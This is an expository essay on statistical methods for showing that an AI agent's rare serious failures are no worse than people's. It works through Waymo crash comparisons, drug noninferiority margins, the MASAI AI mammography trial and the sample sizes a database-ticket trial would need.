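People under-report their failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that police never hear of 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. Driverless car companies have had to report their crashes to NHTSA since 2021, including, until mid-2025, the most trivial ones. An uncorrected comparison therefore makes people look safer than they are. The ticket example could have the same problem, because an engineer who destroys an obscure old table may tell nobody, while a log records every command the agent runs. If a third of the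 engineers' losses go unrecorded, a recorded rate of 1 in 10,000 means a true rate of 1.5 in 10,000, and twice the baseline is 3 in 10,000 rather than 2.

The definition of a crash can matter even more. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads that appear in the federal data, or 7.4 per million miles. Police recorded 4.1 crash involvements per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. On these raw figures, the cars' crash rate was 83% higher than that of human drivers. After Teoh and colleagues removed the crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, the cars' rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

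When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet's crash rate includes each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the lower figure would make a fleet just as safe as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

People and driverless cars also drive in different conditions. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets it serves have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If a company tested a car only in Phoenix and compared it with drivers in San Francisco, a car no better than the average Phoenix driver would seem 71% safer.

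### Which human is the standard

Human crash records include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept this because it reflects how people actually drive, but they add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a car safe. They also consider it legitimate to compare driverless cars with how well a person could drive.

British law sets a target above the average driver's safety. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

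Nobody knows how many miles people drive carefully, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers. Waymo therefore reports no such rate, and uses reconstructed or simulated conflicts to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict.

A driverless car may also be attentive without being careful. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo says its car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, faster than a human could have. But Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that the car was 40 feet outside a zone with a 15-mile-an-hour limit. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

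The company in the ticket example has to make the same choice. Suppose exhausted engineers on night shifts handle a tenth of its tickets, and half of all data losses happen on those tickets. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the rate for the other engineers is only about 0.56 in 10,000. If the company used the other engineers as its standard, the limit would fall to 1.1 in 10,000, and a failure-free test would need about 27,000 tickets instead of 15,000.

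### Human baselines for software agents

Software agents have no equivalent of police crash records. Researchers do measure how well people do the tasks they give to AI models, but Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of these human baselines and found that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons.

These baselines also don't seem to measure how often people cause rare, serious damage while working. They usually record how often people solve a problem, how well they do it or how long they take. A bigger study of the same type would not help much, since even 1,000 tickets would probably include no data loss. A company that wants a baseline will probably have to build one from its own incident reports, backup restorations and database logs, with an audit to find losses that nobody reported.

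### Waymo's record through June 2026

Driverless cars provide the most evidence on rare failures by an AI agent. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. In the peer-reviewed journal paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving.

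The table gives the number of crashes expected if people had driven the same distance. The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
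| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance does not plausibly explain these gaps. Even at the upper end of its interval, Waymo would have had about 9 serious-injury crashes against 58 expected, so the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the cars to be no safer than people.

Waymo corrects for under-reporting only in the last row, assuming that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The 32% estimate has no confidence interval, comes from several sources and may differ between cities.

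The serious-injury row has no correction, which probably favours people. Another rule may favour Waymo, which counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it and marks the outcome "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Waymo has only three serious crashes on record, so three more from missing reports would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected. A driverless car can avoid running a red light but has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Waymo counts such crashes because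 the human benchmark also includes them, and removing blameless crashes from only one side would bias the comparison.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on the police. In a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. A later study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. When researchers compared Waymo only with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the gap. However, Waymo staff helped write these studies, and liability claims depend on who has to pay as well as on who was hurt.

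### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues made their own comparison using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, involved manual driving, were not crashes or lacked a usable description. That left 736 crashes from all companies. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side.

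They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. At the human rate, the cars would have been in about 203. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. If they had counted only the definite cases, they would have had 25 crashes and a reduction of 88%. But the federal data record police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers coded "no", 42% of those they coded "maybe" and 68% of the definite cases. Applying those shares to Waymo's driverless crashes would give about 83 with police involvement and a reduction of 59%.

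Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written version of the reasonable-person test. The result was yes or maybe for 26.8% of a comparable set, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. These checks change the size of the advantage, but none removes it.

IIHS's news release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. The exact confidence interval runs from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, which is too wide to show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than people there. Waymo's later data, covering 21 million miles in the city, show 84% fewer injury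 crashes.

Waymo (2025) reports that California police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. This may be why the institute found such a small advantage in San Francisco for crashes of all severities. For injury crashes in the same city, its figures give a reduction of about 76%.

The two benchmarks also differ. The institute puts the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. The under-reporting correction explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography, since the institute included Oakland and other surrounding areas while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets its cars use.

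Waymo's choice makes sense for judging its own service. A rough way to test how much the result depends on that choice is to compare Waymo's overall injury-crash rate through June 2026, 0.67 per million miles, with the institute's uncorrected human rate of 1.49. Waymo's rate is 55% lower, even though the comparison is biased against Waymo because its rate includes injuries that police never recorded.

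### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in that period. On January 19, 2025, a Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 miles an hour was in a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco that also involved a Waymo, according to the law firm page DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*. On September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a right turn. A second vehicle hit the motorcyclist less than a second later and fled, according to Boing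 Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). The Waymo was travelling at 8 miles an hour, according to the federal crash report reposted in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

Waymo's fleet had two fatal crashes where six were expected, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound on its fatal crash rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 2.2. Waymo has nearly reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to prove a lower death rate, but their figure assumed no deaths. With a third fatal crash, the fleet would need a total of about 350 million miles to bring the bound below the institute's human rate.

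A third may already have happened. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The crash happened after the June cut-off, and Dallas is not one of the five cities in the comparison.

Other people appear to have caused both of the earlier crashes, so Waymo could be counted as having caused none. That count is a fair measure if human drivers are also counted only for the crashes they caused. Suppose that half of the drivers in fatal crashes are blameless. Then human drivers would have caused about three fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, and a fleet as dangerous as they are would have a 5% chance of causing none. This suggests that Waymo's cars cause fewer fatal crashes than human drivers do, but it depends on an invented share of blame and on a judgement about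 who caused each crash.

The reduction in deaths is probably smaller than the 95% reduction in serious injuries. If fatal crashes were also reduced by 95%, about 0.3 would be expected, and the chance of seeing two or more would be only about 4%. Waymo's cars may well prevent most fatal crashes, but the reduction is perhaps smaller because a car that drives well is still exposed to other people's extreme speeding.

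### Objections to the comparison

Many of Waymo's cars are empty, so they have nobody inside to be hurt in a crash. This was true in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes in the institute's study. Jang estimates the effect using crashes of similar severity across all driverless operators. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes with human drivers and 28% of the driverless crashes, but in 44% of the driverless crashes where the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between the human and driverless injury rates.

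Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply, and pedestrian injuries also support it, because an empty car is no less dangerous to pedestrians. There were 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected.

Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo and to human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark addresses much of this problem by using the same cities and similar streets. It doesn't account for weather, and it cannot adjust for time of day because the official human mileage is a yearly average. In the institute's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's. Without mileage by hour, nobody can tell whether Waymo drives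 more at night. If it does, the benchmark may understate how often people would crash in the same conditions, because crash rates are higher at night.

Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute, who finds the conclusions more convincing because the results are consistent across locations. That consistency makes it harder to attribute the results to one unusual city, but it provides no evidence about driving in snow, since none of the five cities gets much. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo twice suspended driverless rides in 2026.

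Waymo supplies much of the evidence itself. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Its record is little evidence of how safe other companies' cars are. The institute counted 41 driverless crashes for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but the study could not give a crash rate for Cruise.

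Companies also write the crash descriptions. In Jang's study, data on where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The language model, using the companies' descriptions, identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Anyone who judges fault from these descriptions, as Understanding AI and the institute did, risks the same error.

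Waymo has changed its analysis several times. In October 2024 it widened its definition of an injury crash and started adjusting the benchmark for location. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its main page. Later that year it dropped the comparison for crashes of any severity, because new federal rules required reports of some minor crashes but not others. Waymo explained each change and publishes its data, and the wider injury definition made its results look worse. Still, a drug company would have had to commit to these choices before seeing the results.

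Crash counts also miss some of the harm a car can cause. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records count human drivers' crashes the same way. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count even if the comparison covered freeways.

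Some dangerous behaviour causes no crash. Austin's school district reported several cases of Waymos passing school buses that had stopped for children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating one case in which, it says, the car moved off after a remote worker answered "No" to a prompt. Human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt. The case also shows that the crash record measures the software together with the people who assist it. If a company kept the software but used fewer remote workers, the old record might no longer apply.

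Cheap driverless taxis could also lead to more driving, and so to more crashes in total. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to increase by more than 80% before crashes went up, but this understates the increase needed. If the cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive between five and six times as many miles as the people they replace before injury crashes went up.

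For a decision about release, the most serious limitation of accident records is that enough miles may accumulate only after release. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove 74,000 miles there that year. Measured against the human rate across its five cities, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its cars cause fewer of them. It passed that distance in 2024, about four years after opening the service.

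## Controlled trials against people: noninferiority margins

A controlled trial lets the company compare its agent with people before release. The company assigns each ticket at random to the agent or to an engineer, over the same months and under the same rules, and counts the databases each side destroys. Random assignment removes a weakness of the driverless-car comparisons, because one side can get easier work only by chance. The trial also measures the engineers' failure rate, so the company doesn't have to reconstruct it from old records.

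Before the trial starts, the company must set a noninferiority margin, M. For rare harms, M is often a limit on the ratio r, the agent's true failure rate divided by the engineers' rate. The null hypothesis is that r ≥ M, meaning the agent is unacceptably worse. The agent passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for r is below M.

### How drug regulators set the margin

Regulators worked out the theory of margins for trials of effectiveness. Suppose a new antibiotic is easier to take than the standard one. Doctors can't ethically give placebo to patients with a serious infection, so the maker compares the new drug with the standard one. The danger is that the new drug is worse by enough to cancel the whole benefit of treatment.

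*Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes the FDA's approach to setting a noninferiority margin, which uses two quantities. M1 is the comparator's entire effect relative to placebo, which analysts estimate from earlier trials. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept.

In an invented example, the standard antibiotic cured 30 percentage points more patients than placebo in earlier trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 to 40. The fixed-margin method sets M1 at the cautious end of that interval, 20 points. If the new drug must keep at least half of the effect, M2 is 10 points, and the drug passes if the confidence interval for its shortfall is entirely below 10 points.

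In *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*, Konstan, Ramsey and colleagues (2026) describe keeping half of the existing treatment's effect as only a starting point for discussion. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a childhood vaccine that prevents 96% of cases. A replacement that kept half of that effect would prevent 48%, which would hardly be attractive even if it spared children an injection.

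The synthesis method skips the fixed margin and combines the old and new data in one calculation. Let E be the comparator's estimated effect relative to placebo, L the new drug's estimated shortfall against the comparator, s_E and s_L their standard errors, and f the fraction of the effect that the new drug must keep. The new drug passes if:

Fixed margin: L + 1.96 · s_L < (1 − f) · (E − 1.96 · s_E)

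Synthesis: L + 1.96 · √(s_L² + (1 − f)² · s_E²) < (1 − f) · E

With E = 30, s_E = 5, s_L = 4 and f = 0.5, the fixed-margin method passes a drug with an observed shortfall of up to about 2 points, while the synthesis method allows nearly 6. The fixed-margin method is stricter because it uses worst-case values for both estimates at once. The synthesis method needs fewer patients but relies more heavily on the old trials.

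Both methods rely on the constancy assumption, that the comparator works as well now as it did in those trials. This assumption fails if, for example, bacteria have since become resistant to the standard antibiotic. A noninferiority trial also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. If most of the patients would have recovered anyway, a useless drug will look as good as the standard drug and pass. A superiority trial that succeeds has shown assay sensitivity by finding a difference, but a noninferiority trial has no such built-in check unless it includes a placebo group.

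Few published trials follow the theory closely. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* (Wangge, Klungel and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 232 drug trials, of which 90% concluded that the new drug was noninferior. Only 6% had a placebo group to check assay sensitivity, and 3.9% discussed constancy. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* (Althunian, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) later reviewed 273 margins and found that the method was explained for only 42%. Thirteen margins came from the fixed-margin method, one trial used the synthesis method, and 42 margins were based on expert opinion.

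### When the comparator is a person

M1 has no useful counterpart in the ticket trial. The equivalent of a placebo group would be tickets that nobody works on. Disks would stay full and tables out of date, but nobody would destroy data while trying to fix them. Compared with doing nothing, the engineers raise the rate of data loss from about zero to 1 in 10,000. They provide no protection against this harm that the agent could preserve, so neither method can produce a margin. Some jobs do have an M1 because the worker's task is to prevent the harm. For example, a radiologist who reads mammograms finds cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed.

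M2 still applies as a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable. If the company handles 100,000 tickets a year, its engineers destroy about ten databases. By choosing a margin of 2, the company accepts some risk of deploying an agent that destroys nearly twenty. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the agent saves and who gets the savings. Customers should have some say here, because they lose the data while the company keeps the money. Schumi and Wittes describe asking patients what loss of benefit they would accept, though they doubt that the patients' answer alone would satisfy a regulator.

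The constancy assumption is mostly unnecessary because the engineers work during the trial itself. Assay sensitivity still matters, because if the trial contains only easy tickets, a reckless agent may destroy nothing, and its record will look like the engineers'.

A ratio margin gives some protection against this. If neither the agent nor the engineers destroy any data, the ratio has no upper limit, so the agent can't pass. With a difference margin of 1 extra loss per 10,000 tickets, the agent would pass once each side had completed about 37,000 tickets without a loss. But a difference margin is stricter when the engineers perform poorly. If they destroy data on 5 tickets in 10,000, a ratio margin of 2 allows the agent to destroy data on almost 10 in 10,000, while the difference margin allows almost 6.

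The company could also test the trial's sensitivity by adding a third group, as drug trials do with placebo. It could give some tickets to an old version of the agent with a known dangerous fault, working on copies of the databases. If the trial can't show that this version is worse than the engineers, a pass for the new agent is very little evidence that it is as safe as they are.

### How many failures the trial needs

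The size of a trial with a ratio margin depends on the number of failures it observes. If the agent has a failures and the engineers have e, on equal numbers of tickets, the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated ratio is about √(1/a + 1/e). With D failures in total, split evenly, this becomes 2/√D. If the true ratio is 1, the distance to the margin is ln M. For the agent to pass with the desired power, that distance must equal (z_α + z_β) standard errors, which gives:

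D ≈ 4(z_α + z_β)² / (ln M)²

Here z_α is 1.96 for a 2.5% risk of false certification, and z_β is 1.28 for 90% power. The last column of the table assumes that both sides fail on 1 ticket in 10,000.

| Ratio margin | Failures needed, both sides together | Tickets needed, both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 1,260 | 12.6 million |
| 1.3 | about 610 | 6.1 million |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.2 million |
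| 2 | 88 | 880,000 |

In a trial with a margin of 2 that ends with 88 destroyed databases, the agent passes if it destroyed 49 or fewer of them, because at 50 the upper bound on the ratio is just over 2.

A safer agent needs a smaller trial. If the agent is twice as safe as the engineers, the distance from the true ratio to the margin is ln 4 instead of ln 2. The trial then needs only about 330,000 tickets, with around 25 losses. Schumi and Wittes find the same effect in effectiveness trials. When the standard treatment succeeds in 50% of patients and the margin is 5 points, a trial needs about 2,100 patients per group if the new treatment is equally good, but about 1,000 if it succeeds in 52.5%.

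Comparing the agent with people requires a large sample. The next table shows the sample size that a test of the agent alone would need with the same 2.5% risk of false certification and roughly 90% power. The earlier one-arm figures were lower because they were calculated with a 5% risk.

| Design | Agent as safe as the engineers | Agent twice as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, fixed limit of 2 in 10,000 | about 160,000 tickets | about 58,000 tickets |
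| Agent against engineers, ratio margin of 2 | about 880,000 tickets | about 330,000 tickets |

The trial needs more than five times as many tickets because it has two groups, and because uncertainty about the engineers' rate adds to uncertainty about the agent's. A difference margin of 1 in 10,000 would need roughly half as many tickets as the ratio margin. Giving the agent more tickets reduces the number the engineers must handle, but only to about 220,000, even if the agent handles an unlimited number. At half an hour per ticket, that is nearly 60 years of work for one person.

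*The tyranny of non-inferiority trials* (2024) makes a similar complaint about medicine, arguing that the size and cost of these trials have prevented researchers from testing lower doses and shorter treatments that could be cheaper and less toxic. A small company with a few thousand tickets a year could not run a trial against its own engineers. A test against a fixed limit is the only one of these it could hope to run.

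A larger company could halve the number of tickets it needs, from 880,000 to 440,000, by having the agent repeat each of the engineers' tickets on a copy of the database. The agent and the engineers would then get exactly the same work. This also avoids a live trial, in which an agent as safe as the engineers would destroy about 44 customers' databases before anyone had approved it. The copies have to be realistic, though, and some tickets are hard to reproduce. For example, an engineer who is unsure about a deletion can phone the customer, but the company can't have the agent ask the same question again without annoying the customer or giving away the answer.

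### Margins for harm in drug trials

The FDA applied ratio margins to a serious side effect in its 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs. Studies of muraglitazar and rosiglitazone had raised concern about heart risks, according to *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*. The guidance asked each maker to pool its trials and compare the number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug with the number in the control groups.

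For a diabetes drug to be approved, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for its risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If the bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the maker also had to run a safety trial after approval, as *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* explains. That trial had to bring the bound below 1.3. If the bound was already below 1.3, the maker didn't need to run the trial, according to *Updates on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*.

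By the formula, a trial of a drug as safe as its comparator needs 122 events for a 90% chance of meeting the first margin and 610 for the same chance of meeting the second. A drug could therefore reach patients with a fifth of the evidence, provided its maker then collected the rest. An agent developer could do the same by first releasing the agent to a few customers under the wider margin. Those customers would bear the risk that the agent would fail the narrower margin.

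Smith, Goldfine and Hiatt (2016), in *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes*, counted 17 large trials under the guidance, completed or in progress, with more than 140,000 participants. One of them, SAVOR-TIMI 53, compared saxagliptin with placebo in 16,492 patients. The rates of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death were practically the same in both groups. The hazard ratio (the ratio of event rates over time) was 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12, so the drug easily met the 1.3 margin. However, 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo, and the margin did not cover heart failure. An agent could similarly pass a trial on data loss while exposing more passwords than the engineers do.

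Members of an FDA advisory committee later urged the agency to abandon the two-step approach, as Pink Sheet's *Longer, Broader Phase II/III Trials Could Replace CV Outcomes Trials* reported. In 2020 the agency issued a draft to replace the guidance. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft asked for at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late-stage trials, including 1,500 patients treated for one year and 500 for two, instead of asking every maker to rule out a specific degree of heart risk. This was a return to counting exposure, where a harm that never appears in 4,000 patient-years has an upper bound on its rate of 7.5 per 10,000 patient-years. The change broadened the search for harm but no longer guaranteed that any particular harm was within a margin.

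The FDA also required margins for asthma inhalers that contain long-acting beta-agonists, drugs that keep the airways open. In 2003, researchers stopped a trial of salmeterol, one of these drugs, after deaths in the salmeterol group reached four times the number in the placebo group, according to *Long-acting beta-agonists plus inhaled corticosteroids safety*. It remained unclear whether the drugs were dangerous when patients took them with an inhaled steroid. In 2011, the FDA ordered the makers to find out (American Thoracic Society, *Important Label Changes ICS/LABA*, 2017).

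Three trials enrolled about 35,000 adults and teenagers, and a fourth enrolled children. Each compared the combination with the steroid alone for six months and counted asthma-related hospital stays, intubations (a breathing tube put into the windpipe) and deaths. The adult trials had a margin of 2, and all four trials met their margins. Optum (2017) reports 116 serious events on the combination and 105 on the steroid alone in the pooled adult trials, a hazard ratio of 1.10 with an interval from 0.85 to 1.44. The FDA removed its most prominent warning about asthma deaths from the combined products.

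Nearly all of the serious asthma events were hospital stays. The FDA counted only five intubations and deaths across the trials. Both deaths in the adult trials occurred in the combination group, which is compatible with no difference in death rates and also with a large increase. The trials therefore ruled out a doubling of serious asthma events, but the conclusion about deaths assumes that deaths follow the same pattern as hospital stays.

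### An AI system in breast cancer screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden applied a noninferiority margin to an AI system's rare, serious failures. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. The failure is an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last round.

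In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used a computer to randomly assign each woman's images to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists always made the final decision about whether to call a woman back for more tests.

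The margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. Lång and colleagues say they chose it by considering both interval cancers and radiologists' workload, and the same reason appears in the trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group. This is a reduction of 44.2%, or about 92,000 fewer readings per 100,000 women. At the control group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would be about 35 more per 100,000 women. If a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, the margin allows at most one extra interval cancer for about every 52 hours of radiologist time saved.

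The trial randomised 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below the noninferiority margin of 1.2, so AI-supported screening met the noninferiority criterion. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes 1.

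The trial passed narrowly, despite the ratio of 0.88. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With 84 in the AI group, the upper bound would have been 1.21 and the trial would have failed. In a trial of this size, AI-supported screening could pass only if its observed rate of interval cancers was at least a tenth lower than that of the usual method.

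Lång and colleagues expected 100,000 women to provide at least 80% power to show a ratio of at most 1.2. If the two methods are equally good, the formula gives a power of only about 23%. With 175 interval cancers in total, the standard error is 2/√175, or 0.151, so ln 1.2 is only 1.21 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the trial would have needed about 945 interval cancers, or some 540,000 women at the control group's rate. With 100,000 women, 80% power requires AI support to prevent nearly a quarter of interval cancers. Lång and colleagues based their calculation on the interval cancer rate in the existing programme, but they don't give that rate or the true ratio they assumed.

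The pass is valid despite the low power, because the risk of passing a method that is 20% worse was still 2.5%. But low power makes a pass alone less informative. A method exactly as good as the usual one was about 9 times as likely to pass as one at the margin, compared with 36 times if power had been 90%.

Other results support the conclusion. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the control group. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89). Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists using AI did not find the extra cancers by calling back many more healthy women.

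The trial compared one radiologist with AI support, or two for the highest-risk examinations, with two radiologists without it. It provides no direct evidence about an AI system that reads mammograms alone. In the ticket example, the equivalent trial would compare two engineers who check each other with one engineer who approves commands proposed by an agent. A company that passed such a trial and then removed the engineer would be releasing a system it had never tested.

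### Ways for a bad agent to pass

Standards can slip over several trials even if every trial is sound. Suppose each new agent only has to be noninferior to the last one. In a trial with a margin of 2, 880,000 tickets and a comparator that fails on 1 ticket in 10,000, an agent that fails 30% more often than the comparator has about a 57% chance of passing. After three such 30% increases, the newest agent fails 2.2 times as often as the engineers did. Schumi and Wittes call this "biocreep" in drugs and "technocreep" in devices.

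The company can remedy this by comparing every new agent with the engineers, as long as some engineers still do the work. If agents take over the tickets, after a few years there may be none left who do, and those the company brings back may be out of practice. The company should therefore also keep the fixed limit of 2 in 10,000, which doesn't depend on the comparator.

A carelessly run trial can also pass a bad agent. Mistakes that blur the difference between the two groups usually make a new treatment more likely to fail a superiority trial, but they help it pass a noninferiority trial. Suppose the agent destroys data on 3 in 10,000 tickets and the engineers on 1 in 10,000. In a properly run trial of 880,000 tickets with a margin of 2, the agent has practically no chance of passing. If a fault in the assignment software sends 30% of each side's tickets to the other side, the agent's apparent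 rate falls to 2.4 in 10,000 and the engineers' rises to 1.6, so the ratio is only 1.5. The agent's chance of passing rises to about 46%.

False alarms have a similar effect. If the auditors wrongly record a data loss on 1 ticket in 10,000 on both sides, the apparent rates become 4 and 2 in 10,000, and the ratio drops from 3 to 2.

One safeguard is to analyse the data both by the side each ticket was assigned to and by who actually did the work. Drug regulators want to see both analyses. In MASAI the mixing was too small to matter. Each group had more than 50,000 women. Software failures left 342 examinations in the AI group without an AI reading, and 30 women in the control group received an AI reading at a repeat examination.

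For agents, the two analyses can differ for a legitimate reason. Suppose the agent passes the hardest 5% of its tickets to an engineer. An analysis by assignment includes those tickets in the agent's record, which is right if the agent will have the same help after release. An analysis that removes them leaves the agent with easier tickets than the engineers, which makes the agent look better than it is.

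Hiding the source of the work from the people who judge the outcomes also helps. Among the trials that Wangge and colleagues reviewed, 34% had no such masking. But masking offers weaker protection in a noninferiority trial than in a superiority trial, because a judge who wants the agent to pass can score every doubtful case the same way. In the ticket trial, an automated database comparison would leave fewer doubtful cases.

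*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for a related kind of trial, in which researchers randomly give some people access to AI and measure how their performance changes. Its advice to check whether engineers are using AI tools without permission applies directly to the ticket trial, since such use would make the two sides more alike. The guidelines also set a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, in place of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, the ticket trial would need about 139 data losses instead of 88, and 1.4 million tickets. The paper also describes two checklists for clinical trials of AI, SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for reports, which cover matters such as model updates and how people interact with the system.

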